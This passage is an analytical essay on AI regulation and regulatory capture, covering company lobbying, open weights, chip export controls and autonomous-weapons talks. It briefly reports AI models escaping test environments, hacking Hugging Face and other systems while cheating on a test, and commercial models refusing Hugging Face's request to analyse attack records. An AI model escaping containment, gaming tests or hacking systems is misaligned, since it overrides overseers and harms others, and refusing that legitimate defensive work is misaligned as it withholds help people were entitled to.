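Few large companies fit a single row. Google sells closed models and cloud services, and publishes the weights of some smaller models. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and Amazon owns part of Anthropic. Almost any position these companies take will suit one of their businesses, so the predictions are most useful for Anthropic and Nvidia, which depend much more on a single product.

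### Licences, state bills and chips

OpenAI asked for licensing when it led the field. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license AI work above a certain level of capability and revoke licences when needed. At the same hearing IBM, which sells AI to other businesses, opposed a new agency and preferred rules for particular uses. A few days later OpenAI wrote that companies and open-source projects below a high threshold of capability should not need licences.

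Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI. By then OpenAI had more competitors, so a delay would have hurt it more. The White House had also become hostile to regulation, and a company that wanted its goodwill had reason to stop supporting the requirement.

In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a safety bill covering AI models that cost over $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans and pay for audits, and the state could have sued them over serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, got many of them, and then told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Elon Musk supported the bill, although his company xAI would have had to comply. The governor vetoed it.

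SB 53, the less demanding bill that followed, required large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it in September 2025, and Last Week in AI's *Anthropic & Midjourney Lawsuits, Bad Jobs Data* lists Anthropic among the companies the bill would cover, alongside OpenAI, Google and xAI. The bill became law that month. Anthropic was less supportive of a similar bill in New York. Jack Clark, one of its founders, complained in June 2025 that the New York bill was too broad and could hurt smaller companies, although it covered only developers that had spent over $100 million on training. Anthropic and OpenAI spoke well of the weaker version that the governor signed in December.

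Companies' positions on chip export controls have closely followed their sales. China brought Nvidia about $17 billion, or 13% of its revenue, in the financial year that ended in January 2025. That May, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the American controls "a failure" and argued that they had pushed China to develop its own chips. Anthropic, which supports the controls, has no Chinese sales to lose, and the controls may leave more chips for American buyers. Huang could still be right about the controls, and Anthropic about the danger of Chinese military AI.

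In elections, the largest sums have gone towards opposing strict rules. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers of Leading the Future, a political committee that said it had raised $125 million in 2025. It campaigned against Alex Bores, who had sponsored the New York bill. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Brockman also gave $26 million to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports President Trump. Brockman's donations were his own, not OpenAI's. Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. Axios' *AI+ Government* found from official disclosures that Anthropic also spent more on lobbying the federal government in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

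### The dispute over open weights

In the summer of 2026 the companies began to argue about whether cheap Chinese rivals should be available in the United States. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights on 27 July. In blind tests of web-page coding, Kimi beat the best models Anthropic and OpenAI then sold to the public.

American officials had considered acting against Chinese models before. According to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026), in 2025 they discussed several measures:

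- putting Chinese developers on the Entity List, a trade blacklist, which would have cut off American access to their models without a licence;
- an official warning about Chinese developers, to put American companies off using them;
- an order allowing companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for any breach.

Officials who feared that regulation would stifle innovation stopped all of these. Some of those officials had left by July 2026, and Kimi revived the idea. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that the government was already discouraging Chinese models through its own purchasing rules and by pressing companies that used them. Dean Ball, a policy writer who by September was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, guessed on X that the administration would realise it didn't need a ban, because agencies could create enough doubt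 about the legal position of Chinese models, The AI Daily Brief reported. The newsletter's summary does not say that he recommended this approach.

Officials also accused Moonshot of large-scale covert distillation of American models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", Lawfare reported.

#### Sacks's charge

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises the White House, has opposed AI regulation for years. The day after Kimi K3 appeared, he wrote that America was "tying itself in knots" with plans for federal agencies to approve models before release, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Two days later, on 19 July, he called the leading closed laboratories "already a duopoly in terms of AI model revenue" and said they wanted the government to eliminate their open-source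 competition.

An unnamed person close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open-source models. The source did not name the laboratories, and "allies" could include people no laboratory had sent.

Sacks complains both that American approval rules would let Chinese developers catch up and that OpenAI and Anthropic seek those rules for profit. These complaints are consistent only if Washington also keeps Chinese models out of the American market. Otherwise the two companies would lose their lead under the rules and would have no profit motive to seek them. A ban on Chinese models is therefore the most important part of the accusation.

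#### The letter of 24 July

On 24 July 2026, Microsoft published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, asking policymakers to avoid premature restrictions on open models. Microsoft mainly argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without paying frontier prices, which spreads the gains instead of concentrating them. It admits that published weights can't be recalled and that modified copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' models, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure.

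Lichtenberg (2026) counted 25 companies behind the letter on the first day. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, put the number at 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 companies and organisations the next day. Nvidia, AMD, Intel, Meta, Mistral, Replit and Perplexity signed, as expected from the table. So did Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX, which had taken over xAI.

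The table does not predict OpenAI's signature, or those of Google and SpaceX if their closed models were their priority. Of the four big American sellers of closed models, only Anthropic did not sign. Forlini suggests that OpenAI feared a precedent, since the government had recently forced two Anthropic models off the market and OpenAI had needed to work closely with officials before releasing one of its own. If the government could ban Kimi, it could also delay OpenAI's models. OpenAI also gave up little by signing. It joined only after the first announcement, and the letter never mentions China, so a company could sign it and still welcome limits on Chinese models in particular.

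Other signatories had more to gain. Forlini notes that Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on, and that it may need other customers if OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. An executive at Replit, which builds its products on other companies' models, told her that Chinese models would "apply some price pressure". The letter also asks policymakers to expand access to compute for start-ups and researchers. Public money spent on this would go largely to sellers of chips and cloud services, many of which signed, and Stigler listed subsidies first among the things industries want from governments.

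#### Anthropic's answer

After days of questions about Anthropic's absence, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July. In a statement published by Anthropic, he said the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about his main worries, because an authoritarian government could still train a powerful model in secret for its army, and criminals who wanted to misuse an open model would ignore the ban.

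Amodei also asked for tighter controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. All of these would help Anthropic's business. The tests might help most, because open models are harder to control after release, so the strongest of them could fail where an equally capable closed model passed. A testing rule could then in effect ban the open models that compete with Anthropic's. Amodei responds that tests should settle whether open models are riskier, and he cited research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make them safer. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

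The companies also disagree about whether open models help defenders. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, while trying to cheat on a test. Hugging Face wanted to use AI to analyse the attack records, but commercial closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines. Amodei gives biology as a counterexample. He fears that a capable model could help someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while producing and distributing a vaccine takes years. Open models could therefore reduce the danger from cyberattacks but increase the danger from engineered viruses, in which case a single rule for open weights would be wrong for one of them.

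### From a call to slow down to a voluntary accord

The Hugging Face break-in also changed the debate over how fast to develop AI. Altman said it had made OpenAI pause its own training, and that society might need time to adapt to new capabilities, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it.

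In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI (The Times of Israel, *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*), left Anthropic and accused the two companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems do what people intend), supported him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligent systems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

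On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He wrote that investing in safety was no longer enough and that "we must slow the pace" at which models improve, so that work on their risks could keep up. Isaac (2026) reports in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* that Amodei also wanted independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day that a slower pace was needed.

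#### The antitrust suit

Six days later, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They argue that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, so subscribers would get less for their money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

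Amodei had expected trouble of this kind, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI welcomed federal safety rules but saw no need to wait for an exemption before starting work. The plaintiffs treat the essay and the replies as the agreement. It is up to the court to decide whether public statements of support amount to a contract. No outsider has shown that the companies changed their plans together.

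The suit does identify a commercial motive. Each leader spends heavily on research partly because the others do. If they all slow down together, each saves money and none loses its position. The great powers agreed to build fewer battleships in 1922 for the same reason. But the savings last only if every serious competitor slows down too. Suppose the leaders are eight units ahead of a follower and everyone improves by two units a month. If only the leaders slow to one unit a month, the follower catches up in eight months. Leaders who cared only about profit would therefore want Moonshot and Z.ai to slow down as well, but so would leaders who feared the technology. Amodei's call for global cooperation fits both motives.

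#### The White House commitment

On 29 September Trump met the companies' leaders at the White House and signed an accord with Amodei, Brockman, Huang, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* calls the accord the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls work, and a board committee at each company to review the auditors' reports.

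The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and talked of a committee of about ten people to watch over it, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026). The article describes no penalty for a company that breaks its promises, and notes that some signatories were already doing, or had already promised, some of what the accord asks. The accord says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Critics told the reporters that the accord's language was vague and that the country needed legal liability and regulation instead.

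None of the steps they report would slow anyone down. METR's October assessment found that Anthropic's progress was speeding up, and the company released Fable 5.2 in November. Amodei had called for everyone to slow down together, so Anthropic did not break a promise by continuing. But after seventeen days of bargaining, the leaders who had agreed on a slower pace had committed only to audits, which no outsider can enforce.

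### Testing the capture explanation

#### Evidence for capture

Each policy Anthropic supports would also improve its position against its rivals. The newsletter Interconnects calls the campaign against distillation mostly regulatory capture, because the proposed remedies would greatly benefit the organisations asking for them. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner makes the same charge about new liability costs, disclosure laws and chip controls, and accuses Anthropic of trying to "pull the ladder up" behind it. Most of these critics have commercial interests too. Interconnects signed the July letter, as did Atreides Management, the firm of the investor Gavin Baker, who attacked Amodei on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts. Commercial interest is therefore no more reason to dismiss Anthropic's argument than theirs.

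Amodei answered the charge in August, saying that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and favour smaller ones (Kahn 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules Anthropic supported exempt companies with low revenue or low training costs, or apply only to the most advanced models.

The exemptions protect start-ups, but Anthropic has more reason to fear larger rivals. Suppose testing costs a developer $50 million a year. That is under 0.1% of Anthropic's sales at its third-quarter rate of revenue, but nearly 10% for a company just above the $500 million of revenue at which California's law applies in full. A company just below that line would pay nothing. The burden would fall hardest on followers that have grown large enough to compete, such as Mistral or a Chinese developer selling in America. The $50 million figure is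 only an illustration, and much depends on the actual cost of testing.

Kahn compares AI regulation to food safety rules for restaurants. Big chains can follow those rules more easily, but San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. Opening a restaurant doesn't take hundreds of millions of dollars, though, so competition among restaurants is much harder to eliminate. But if the price of compute already keeps nearly everyone out of frontier AI, a testing rule would exclude few additional competitors.

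#### Evidence against it

Some of Anthropic's proposals would hurt it more than most of its rivals. In June 2026 it suggested that the government should be able to block any frontier model that failed independent safety tests, with penalties tied to global revenue. Such rules would affect a leader more than a follower, because a leader releases more frontier models and has more revenue to lose. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published that month, argues that AI is advancing very quickly while political institutions barely move.

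Waiting also hurts a leader more. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro reached a score 64 days after a closed model did. If only American closed models had to wait 30 days for testing, the leader would have had 34 days on the market before Kimi matched it, or a little longer if Moonshot had needed to learn from the released model. It would be strange for a leader to seek such a rule for profit. Amodei wants a global rule that would also cover Kimi, which would preserve the leader's full 64 days.

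The government used a similar power against Anthropic in June. The Heritage Foundation's *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment* suggests that Anthropic may be getting the regulatory capture it wanted, but the same passage says that Anthropic protested. A company that has captured its regulator is not usually the regulator's first target. The protest can still count against Anthropic if it shows that the company supports restrictions only until they apply to it. But Anthropic had proposed a power based on law and independent tests, and the government used export controls instead.

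Most large AI companies have also worked against binding rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047. Bores says OpenAI tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, while its leaders warned of catastrophe. He is not neutral, since the industry has spent money against him in elections, but lobbying records can confirm or refute his claim. If safety rules mainly benefited incumbents, more incumbents should have wanted them. They may instead want a single weak federal law that overrides the states, which would save every large developer money. Stigler's theory covers that kind of favour as well.

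Employees' warnings are harder to explain as a commercial strategy, because many staff own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. Coxon gave up his job. Signing "Pacing the Frontier" was a much smaller sacrifice, since it asks only for the means to slow down later, and executives signed it too. The warnings are good evidence that many people inside the laboratories are frightened, but weaker evidence about what the companies lobby for, because their lobbyists answer to different people and may ask for something else.

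#### Why one position can have two motives

A company's public position is weak evidence of its motive when sincere concern and self-interest would both lead it to take that position. Suppose that 90% of companies that sincerely fear AI would support safety testing, and that 60% of companies interested only in profit would also support it because they could afford it better than their rivals. If the two motives start out equally likely, a company's support for testing raises the chance that it is sincere from 50% to 60% (0.9 ÷ 1.5). Now suppose that half of sincere companies, but only a tenth of profit-seeking ones, would back a rule that would clearly cost them money. From the same starting point, backing that rule raises the chance of sincerity to 83% (0.5 ÷ 0.6). These percentages are invented, but they show why a costly act is stronger evidence of sincerity than public statements.

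One AI executive can have the motives of both the bootleggers and the Baptists, who were different people in Yandle's account. Someone who founds a company because they think AI is dangerous will probably also think it is safer in their own hands than in a rival's, and will then sincerely support rules that happen to help the company. A testing law proposed in good faith can still drive out the trailing companies it burdens most.

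#### What would tell them apart

AI companies sometimes act against their immediate commercial interests, but most of these acts can also be explained commercially. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in and halted the rollout of a new model the day before the White House meeting. Both decisions slowed it relative to its rivals, but they also helped protect it from another embarrassing incident while it was preparing to sell shares.

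Amodei's refusal to support a ban on Chinese open models is slightly stronger evidence that Anthropic's positions don't just follow its interests, because the ban would have helped its sales. The evidence would be stronger if he hadn't asked for other measures that could have some of the same effect. Congress could test Anthropic's motives by offering a law that requires tests for American closed models but not for foreign open ones. Anthropic might accept the law as a poor start if it thought its own models were dangerous, but it would fight the law if it mainly wanted protection from competitors.

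Companies' positions on the details of bills are more revealing than their general views on regulation. Lobbyists ask for particular thresholds, exemptions, deadlines and penalties. A request to lower a threshold until it covers a growing competitor is hard to defend on safety grounds unless the competitor's models are dangerous. OpenAI has now promised to have an external auditor. If it keeps opposing laws that would require one, it will need a better reason than safety, such as the expense of following a different law in every state.

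Another test is whether a company's position changes with its fortunes. OpenAI supported licences when it was ahead and called government approval disastrous after the race tightened. That looks more like interest than conviction, though the politics had changed too. The capture explanation would be much weaker if Anthropic fell well behind and still wanted releases blocked, or if it began publishing strong open-weight models and still wanted them tested. For Moonshot, the test is whether it keeps publishing its weights once it can earn more by selling access.

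Private records would be the best evidence of the companies' motives, as Kuropatkin's estimates were for the Russian proposal of 1898. If the judge lets the antitrust suit proceed, the plaintiffs can demand documents, including what the four companies' executives wrote to colleagues and to one another before 12 September about costs, competitors and danger.

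## Which governments want AI restricted, and whether the limits have held

Companies can lobby for limits on AI, but only governments can make them binding. Governments have argued longest about autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with little or no human control. They negotiate in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose landmine rules many armies ignored. The convention's 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

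### Who voted for limits on autonomous weapons

The UN General Assembly has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023, each time in its disarmament committee first and then in full session. It decides by majority and cannot bind its members on this subject, so its votes show what governments are willing to support in public.

| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | Countries against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
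| Committee, 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | Belarus, India, Mali, Niger, Russia |
| Assembly, 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| Assembly, 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |
| Committee, 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

The Convention on Cluster Munitions' *First Committee Report 2023* (2023) lists the countries that voted no in the first vote. The names for the next two votes come from the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports the vote of 29 October 2026.

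Support has stayed high while the request has become more specific. In 2025 the Assembly asked the convention's members to finish drafting the elements of an agreement "with a view to future negotiations", and in 2026 its committee asked them to start negotiating. But neither resolution required the result to be legally binding, so the 163 votes in favour overstate the support for a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Reuters' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

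The United States voted yes in 2023 and no in 2025. It was the strongest military power throughout, so its relative strength cannot explain the change. By 2025 it had a new president, which fits Vaynman's view that domestic politics decides when states are ready to sign agreements.

### What governments decided in Geneva

The convention's members met from 16 November 2026 to decide whether to begin negotiations. In September they had agreed on a text defining autonomous weapons, as AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported. More than 70 states thought the expert group's work was a good enough basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

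Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed completing a draft protocol (a binding addition to the convention) by 2028. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted to finish within a year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises Guardian reporting. The United States proposed five years of talks towards a non-binding agreement. It argued that the existing law of war is sufficient, while the Red Cross thinks that law does not adequately address the particular risks of autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

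Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the proposal was weakened. His newsletter favours a treaty, but the details match Reuters' shorter account. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. By Friday night supporters of a treaty had given up the word "protocol" and accepted an "instrument" that might contain both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning they offered to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

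The decision of 21 November gives experts two years to draw up rules by consensus, so Russia and the United States can each veto them. It leaves open whether the rules will be legally binding. Nobody has adopted a limit yet, so none has been tested. Armies have already used AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East.

### Do weaker states want the limits?

If autonomous weapons entrench strong armies, weaker states should ask for binding rules and stronger ones should refuse. The United States, Russia and Israel, which all have large weapons industries, refused. Armenia lost a war in 2020 to Azerbaijan, which used Turkish and Israeli drones. It was among the 30 countries that co-sponsored Austria's resolution in 2025, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Pakistan pressed for a decision in Geneva, while its stronger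 rival India voted no in 2023.

Many other countries do not fit:

- Costa Rica, Kiribati and Liechtenstein also co-sponsored the resolution, but they have no armies and so no rival to hold back. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand face no arms race either. They resemble the middle powers that led the campaign against landmines more than Russia in 1898.
- North Korea and Belarus are much weaker than the countries they fear, yet they voted no. Both are close allies of Russia and may simply have followed it.
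- France and Germany, both major arms exporters, joined a call by 50 states in October for a strict negotiating mandate, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). By mid-November they and Britain were proposing talks that left the legal force open.
- China makes more small drones than anyone, but it abstained in 2023 and 2025 instead of voting no. In 2018 it had told the Geneva talks that it favoured a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them.
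- Poland, which decided to leave the landmine treaty in 2025, abstained on autonomous weapons that December. Estonia, Finland, Latvia and Lithuania, which also decided to leave it, did not abstain.

It is also unclear whether these weapons entrench incumbents. A guidance module that costs about $100 helped Ukraine's drones get past Russian jamming, and a small army can copy the software. If autonomous weapons help weaker states catch up, the great powers should be trying to stop their spread, but they aren't. Watts's observation that armies resist bans on weapons they already use explains the votes better than relative strength does. It accounts for the United States, Russia and Israel, and for Türkiye, a major drone exporter that abstained in 2023 and 2025.

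In 2025 the Assembly passed a related resolution, by 118 votes to 9, demanding that humans keep control of nuclear command systems that use AI. Six nuclear states voted no (France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States), which fits the same explanation. But they may have objected mainly to the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, so the vote is poor evidence of what they think about AI.

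Supporters of a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as supporters of a landmine ban did, but it would bind only the countries that joined.

### American controls on chips

The United States has imposed the most ambitious restriction on AI so far, aimed at China. American companies design the best AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest details. The US government therefore had unusual control over supply, but it has repeatedly changed the rules.

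| Date | American rule | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences required to sell China fast AI chips and advanced chipmaking equipment | Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 to fall just within the limits |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits, which covered both of those chips | Nvidia designed the much slower H20 |
| December 2024 | Controls on the high-speed memory that AI chips need | Chinese companies had already stockpiled some |
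| January 2025 | Caps on exports of AI chips to most of the world | The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply |
| April 2025 | Licence required for the H20 | Washington relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to pay it 15% of the revenue |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case review of sales of the H200, about six times as fast as the H20, with 25% going to the government | Beijing at first held up deliveries, then reportedly let a few large companies buy some |

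The first version of the controls left a large gap. DeepSeek trained the model behind its R1 system on 2,048 H800 chips, which Nvidia had sold legally in the year before the limits tightened. That model's quality therefore shows only that the threshold was too high, not that buyers evaded the controls.

Smuggling was a second gap. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Industry analysts expected Nvidia to legally sell China about a million H20s that year. An H20 has less than a sixth of the raw speed of the H100, the chip smugglers most wanted. If most of the smuggled chips were H100s, the middle estimate implies that smuggling brought in about as much raw computing speed as the legal H20 sales, but the true amount could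 be anywhere from a tenth of that to well over twice as much.

Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, which the rules did not forbid. So the controls held only partly. Chinese developers could not openly buy the best chips in the quantities their American rivals did, but they had several legal and illegal ways to get some.

#### The case that the controls slowed China

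Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Moonshot stopped taking subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, which suggests that the shortage lasted into 2026. Chinese substitutes were not good enough to end it. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer, but had to go back to Nvidia's for training. An American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year.

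A rough calculation shows how long such a shortage might delay a developer. Suppose the controls halved its compute, and better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance to a third every year. The developer would then reach each level of performance ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years late, or about seven and a half months. If the controls took away three quarters of its compute, the delay would be about 15 months. CAISI measured Chinese models six to eight months behind American ones in 2026, so a delay of several months is plausible. But American developers also started earlier and spent more, and distillation helps followers catch up sooner, so nobody can say how much of the measured lag comes from the controls.

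#### The case that they sped up substitution

China's government had been funding a domestic chip industry since at least 2014, so it wanted independence from American suppliers long before the 2022 export controls. The controls made Chinese companies want it too. Before 2022, Alibaba and ByteDance had little reason to put up with Huawei's slower chips and less mature software. Afterwards, they had to consider that Washington might cut off any American chip they relied on, as it did with the H20 in April 2025.

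In 2025 Chinese regulators went further than Washington by discouraging companies from buying Nvidia's H20 chip even after the United States allowed its sale again. They also told data centres that received state money to use Chinese chips. Chinese buyers are therefore constrained by their own government as well as by American law. Jensen Huang, who had an obvious interest in making the loss sound large, said that Nvidia's share of China's advanced chip market had fallen from 95% to zero.

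The two arguments concern different rules. Withholding finished chips gives Huawei customers, money and engineers who will fix its software, while withholding chipmaking machines limits how many chips Huawei can have made. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell China its most advanced machines, so Chinese factories need more steps to make a comparable chip and produce more defective ones. On evidence up to early 2026, the controls probably delayed Chinese developers by months and gave Huawei a home market it would otherwise have had to compete for. Whether the controls were worthwhile depends on whether the next few years of AI matter much more than the following ten.

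The changes of 2025 and 2026 also show an incumbent state and an incumbent firm in conflict, as Washington and its software companies were over encryption. The government's share of Nvidia's revenue gave it a reason to want the chips to spread too, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that selling them is dangerous.

### The withdrawal of two models in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to AI models themselves. Its licence requirement for foreign users led Anthropic to switch off its two most advanced models for everyone until 1 July. Export law makes such sudden action easier because it exempts the department from most of the public consultation and court review that other regulators face.

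An executive order that month asked developers to give the government access to their best models up to 30 days before release. Compliance was voluntary, and the order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But after Anthropic lost its two best products for 19 days, other developers had good reason to cooperate. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's analysis concludes that the United States now has a licensing system in practice.

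Unlike an ordinary licence, this arrangement seems to have no published conditions, deadline or way to appeal. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Secret criteria help companies that are on good terms with the White House, whatever their size. They also prevent outsiders from telling whether officials held a model back because it failed a test or because they disliked its maker. The system's advantage is that it is already in place, while a law with proper criteria could take Congress years.

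#### What other countries learned

Governments and companies abroad learned that Washington can cut off their access to an American model even if they have a contract. Supplier regimes usually restrict sales to outsiders but not to members, which gives members a reason to help enforce the restrictions. The June order cut off allies as well as rivals, so it gave countries like Britain and Japan no such reason.

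In June, a hospital that could switch to an open-weight model would have had worse software for 19 days, while one that couldn't switch would have had none. The substitution argument about chips also applies to models, but models can be replaced much faster. Replacing Nvidia's chips means building factories, while replacing a closed model may only mean sending the same requests to a different server. Each time Washington cuts off a model, it therefore makes the Chinese ones more attractive.

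### China's and Europe's own rules

China's government encourages open weights. In July 2025 it proposed international cooperation on open-source AI, and its national AI plan that August promised support for open-source development. This policy suits a challenger whose companies are short of chips, and free open-weight models limit what OpenAI and Anthropic can charge.

Beijing does restrict AI at home. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, which also polices political content. Beijing also restricts exports where China leads. It banned the export of rare earth processing technology in 2023, and in 2025 it used its control of these metals, which electronics and weapons makers need, as leverage against American tariffs and chip controls. Beijing favors open weights in AI, where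 China trails, and withholds technology where China leads, much as the incumbent-and-challenger theory predicts. The theory also implies that Beijing's enthusiasm for open weights may fade if Chinese models take the lead.

The European Union has a large market but few frontier developers, so most of the frontier companies its AI Act affects are foreign. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of revenue, 3% would be about $2 billion. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after both disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.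 Some lawyers think an exemption for research covers such testing. It is too early to tell whether the Commission's powers will change what developers do.

European countries with their own challengers to the leading AI companies were less willing to support rules that would burden the whole field. While the AI Act was being negotiated in 2023, France and Germany tried to weaken its rules for general-purpose models, partly to protect the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

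The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk", and so needs extra testing, if its training took more than 10 trillion trillion computing operations. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 was well above that threshold and Kimi K2.5 below it, although the two performed about equally well. The Commission can designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, but it has to make the case itself. The threshold would burden the leader more than the follower, which is the opposite of what critics of regulatory capture fear, but it would also leave out an open model that nobody can withdraw later.

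### Limiting chips and limiting copies

A limit on released weights fails after one leak, because every copy can be copied again. Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights fill about three terabytes, which an ordinary one-gigabit connection can copy in under seven hours. By contrast, someone who wants to train a frontier model on 100,000 smuggled chips has to move about 12,500 servers, each weighing more than a person, and keep smuggling more as the chips become outdated. Customs officers can miss many of those shipments and still make training slower and more expensive.

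Whether a limit holds depends more on how many parties control the technology than on who wants the limit. Washington could keep most advanced chips from Chinese buyers for several years, despite smuggling, because a handful of companies in a few allied countries make them. It could withdraw a closed model in a day because one company held every copy. It has no comparable way to recall an open model like Kimi. It could punish American firms that use Kimi, but a firm in Brazil or a criminal anywhere could keep using it, as people did with the encryption program PGP in the 1990s.

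Chip controls still have some effect after a model's weights are public, because every copy needs chips to run. Serving Kimi to millions of people takes a great many chips, so a shortage limits how much a country can do with it. But one copy needs only about three servers, and a group planning a cyberattack may not need more than one copy. Chip controls can therefore slow a rival state or a large company, but they do little to stop a small group from misusing a released model. A government worried about such groups has to act before the weights are released, and it can do that only if it has power over the developer.
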